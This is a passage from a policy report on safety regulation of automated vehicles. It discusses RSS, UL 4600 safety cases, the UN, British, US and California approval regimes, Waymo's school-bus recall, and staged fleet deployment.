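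If each driver behind then slows 10 percent more than the one in front, as in the earlier examples, the twentieth loses about 8.7 meters per second, more than half the original speed. The automated vehicle has passed on the start of a traffic wave while following every rule. If people learn to cut in front of automated vehicles more often, these waves will become more frequent without the vehicles ever being at fault.

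The Waymo that stopped on US 101 is a more serious example. A stationary car can't run into anyone, and under rules like these the SUV driver who moved into an occupied lane would be responsible for the pickup's crash.

Proponents of RSS reply that no vehicle can be guaranteed never to be in a crash. A car boxed in on a busy freeway has no escape if the driver alongside swerves into it, so engineers can promise at most that the car won't cause a crash. Proponents also intend RSS as a limit on the rest of the driving software, not as a complete driving policy. Within that limit, the software can still drive smoothly and keep out of other people's way.

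This is a good answer to the criticism that RSS fails at its own task. It also means an RSS proof cannot justify releasing a fleet on its own, because the proof doesn't cover traffic waves, blocked ambulances or long queues for remote assistance.

### Safety cases and changed assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An RSS proof could be one part of it, along with test results, crash data and plans for emergencies. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an automated vehicle should cover. Koopman led the drafting of the standard, which doesn't require a particular number of test miles or set a pass mark.

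It deals with changed assumptions by attaching measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in the argument. Each indicator has a threshold. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has crashed, and the company has to investigate and revise the vehicle or the argument.

Suppose a company's safety case assumes that no more than one merging driver in 1,000 leaves less than 5 meters in front of its cars. The fleet meets 40,000 merging drivers a week, so there should be no more than about 40 such merges. If the cars record 70, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the company learns about the change within a week instead of after hundreds of millions of miles of driving. It can then rerun its tests with pushier simulated drivers, change the software or keep its cars off the busiest ramps.

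The method works only for assumptions that someone has written down. Before the San Francisco outage, an indicator of how long cars waited for remote staff might have given an early warning, but only if engineers had considered slow responses a safety problem. A company might also set its thresholds too loosely, which is one reason for outsiders to review its safety case.

### Four approval regimes

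Regulators increasingly want safety cases too, but they differ in what else they require. The table compares four regimes as of December 2026.

| | Before release | Other road users | Whole fleets | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation (not yet in force) | Safety case, audit of safety management, credible tests | Drive at least as well as a competent and careful human | No numerical requirement | Company monitors and reports safety-relevant events |
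| Britain (partly in force) | Vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally | Draft principles on predictability and safe interaction | Annual government review | Safety data, penalties, independent investigations |
| US federal rules | No approval; companies certify their own vehicles | No specific standard for automated driving | Recalls can cover every car with a fault | Crash reports and defect investigations |
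| California | Staged permits, test miles, safety case | Notices for traffic violations; fast answers to first responders | Limits on fleet size; orders to leave emergency areas | Reports on hard braking, immobilized cars, failures and mileage |

**The UN regulation.** In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The version for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals is still a draft. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives those countries six months to object. The draft will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

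The United States belongs to the other treaty, under which countries decide for themselves how much to adopt. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that can't adopt the rule has to tell the forum why. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the rule into its own regulations.

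Both versions rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, as one of the drafting group's chairs explained in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and companies must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Whether these reports would reveal a change in other drivers' habits depends on what counts as significant, and a thousand closer merges without a collision might not count.

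The draft also prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic, which is more relevant to the problems in this report than any rule about collisions. But almost every car makes others slow down at times. A British proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that normal interactions, such as joining from a ramp or waiting to turn, don't break the rule. It is harder to say when ordinary delays add up to an unreasonable one. For example, a ten-second wait at a junction is normal, but fifty cars in a row each waiting that long could block the street.

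A rule can change how people drive. GlobalAutoRegs also summarizes a survey about fitting automated vehicles with special lamps. In it, 64 percent of drivers agreed they would change lanes to keep away from a vehicle that had them, and 78 percent of cyclists agreed they would slow down. People may behave differently once they are used to the lamps, so a regulator who requires them should measure the response more than once.

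To pass the "self-driving test" required by Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. In June 2026, the Department for Transport proposed ten principles for judging whether a vehicle can do this in *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation*. Three are directly about interaction: vehicles should behave in ways that other road users understand, interact safely with those road users (particularly the most vulnerable), and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services.

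The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early British fleets will be too small to provide enough data. The rule of three supports that decision. The regulator has at least heard that drivers may adapt, because one respondent to an earlier consultation warned that people might drive more aggressively around overly cautious vehicles.

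But the department also reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles will collectively be as safe as such drivers. That doesn't follow, because waiting for confirmation at a dark signal is careful behavior for one car but blocked streets when hundreds of cars did it. The annual review of the whole fleet that the Act requires could catch such problems, but only after they have happened.

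Much of this system is unfinished. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* noted in January 2026 that many of the Act's provisions were not in force. In September, lawyers were awaiting a further consultation and expected wider deployment from 2027, according to *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A permit route for driverless taxis opened in May, but nobody had used it by early September. London's first robotaxi service kept a human in the driver's seat because its cars have ordinary private-hire licenses, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). Local consent may bring citywide effects into approval decisions, since the London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) treats traffic and congestion as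 one of the criteria for allowing a service.

In the United States, companies certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates possible defects afterward rather than approving vehicles in advance. The standards must be specific and objective, which works better for brakes and airbags than for how a car merges. Sidley notes that the US has no federal regulation on automated driving comparable to the EU's. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority.

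California's April 2026 rules deal most directly with fleets. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 miles for each phase for ordinary cars. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious incident shows only that such incidents happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. The minimum also gives local drivers almost no time to adapt to a new company's cars, since Waymo's California fleet now drives 50,000 miles in just over three hours.

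The later requirements are stronger. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an emergency area, order their fleets to leave it within two minutes. The motor vehicle department can limit fleet size, location, speed and operation in bad weather. The San Bruno officers couldn't write a ticket, but since July 1 police have been able to issue a notice when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Reports of hard braking and immobilized cars should also help, because they cover events that don't appear in crash data.

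### The school-bus recall

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how the federal system works when incidents continue after a company fixes a fault. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* traces the recalled software to a release on August 20, 2025. With this software, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

The August release may not be the whole explanation. Atlanta's schools reported six violations beginning in May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first did happen in May, the release could not have caused it.

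NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025 after media reports. Because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, the agency inferred that there had probably been other cases. In Austin, Waymos were breaking the school-bus law about 1.5 times a week, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the problem was fixed, but Waymo declined.

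Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17 and said they were now better than human drivers around school buses. But the district had already counted at least five violations after Waymo first told it about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district recorded at least one more after November 17, according to Wilkins's *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. Waymo filed the recall in December, when the new software was already in its cars.

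NHTSA has since confirmed that violations continued. In November 2026, it closed the first investigation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymos to check whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents took place after the date Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The NTSB is investigating separately, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

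The later violations show that the update did not fully solve the problem, but they do not show that it had no effect. Waymo's fleet was growing, and schools and reporters were watching more closely, so more incidents could have come to light even if each car was behaving better. To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how many times Waymos encountered a stopped school bus before and after it, and in what share of those encounters they drove past the bus.

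Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If the Austin district kept watching as closely as before, and there were 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, there would have been about 30 violations at the old rate. By the rule of three, none in 20 weeks would mean that the rate is now probably below 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it was. This would be strong evidence of improvement, probably from later updates. However, a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it, so Waymo's own logs would be more reliable.

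The case also shows that recalls are poorly suited to software that keeps changing. A recall normally identifies a defect and a remedy, but Waymo has continued to update its software, and NHTSA is now investigating a remedy from a year earlier. Waymo told reporters it would welcome discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can update over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. A UL 4600 indicator would work better because it could track the share of encounters in which a Waymo drives past a bus with its lights flashing, across software versions, and alert the company and the regulator when that share rises above a threshold.

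### Staged deployment and fleet limits

Staged deployment means starting with a small fleet and expanding only if the evidence stays good. It limits the harm from a fault that tests missed and gives a company time to see how people respond. Each stage has to last long enough for drivers to learn how the vehicles behave, which could take months. The company should measure drivers' behavior, such as the gaps they leave when merging, as well as counting crashes.

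A small fleet may not reveal the problems of a large one. In the invented blackout example, 800 cars sent 600 requests an hour to staff who could answer 480. With 400 cars, the staff would receive only 300 requests an hour and keep up easily, so a successful stage with 400 cars would wrongly suggest that they could handle 800.

A fleet-level stress test could expose this early. The company could run the 400 cars with half the staff, who can answer only 240 requests an hour, and see the queue start to grow. The requests could be simulated so that no car has to wait in traffic. The company would still need drills on closed streets to see how stranded cars block each other, and practice with the city's dispatchers to check that someone answers the phone. Drills cost money and take staff time, and they can't reproduce every emergency. The crowds and closed roads of July 4 caused trouble even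 though Waymo had prepared for the event.

Limits on fleet density reduce the number of cars that can fail in one place. They need to cover all companies together, since five fleets of 200 cars can crowd the same streets as much as one fleet of 1,000. The right limit also depends on the situation. A downtown that can handle 200 robotaxis on an ordinary evening may have room for only 50 during a fireworks show. But a strict limit makes passengers wait longer and may send some of them back to human drivers.

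### Injuries that delay leaves unprevented

By Waymo's figures, its cars have had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. A fleet driving 500,000 miles a week would cover 13 million miles in six months, so if a city delayed it that long, there might be about 40 more injury crashes.

This estimate assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. If only miles with a passenger replace human driving, and 48 percent of miles are empty, as in California, the estimate falls to about 17. It would be lower if some passengers would otherwise have taken a train, and higher if they would have taken taxis, which also drive empty between rides. Another company's cars might be less safe than Waymo's, in which case delay could prevent injuries.

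In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made a broader argument against waiting. They compared introducing automated vehicles when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Earlier introduction saved more lives in almost all of their scenarios. The Department for Transport similarly argues against setting a standard above that of a careful and competent driver, because doing so would probably delay the benefits.

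These are good reasons not to hold back a safe vehicle until every uncertainty is gone, but weaker reasons not to limit temporarily where or when it can drive, since a limit preserves much of the benefit. For example, Waymo could still offer city rides while California banned its driverless cars from freeways.

The Austin district's request was broader, covering more than eight hours of each school day. Two narrower options would have been to route cars away from school-bus stops while buses were running, or to make every car that stopped for a bus wait for remote staff before moving. The second would have added to the same queue of remote-staff requests that failed in San Francisco a few weeks later, so Waymo would first have had to check that its staff could answer them.
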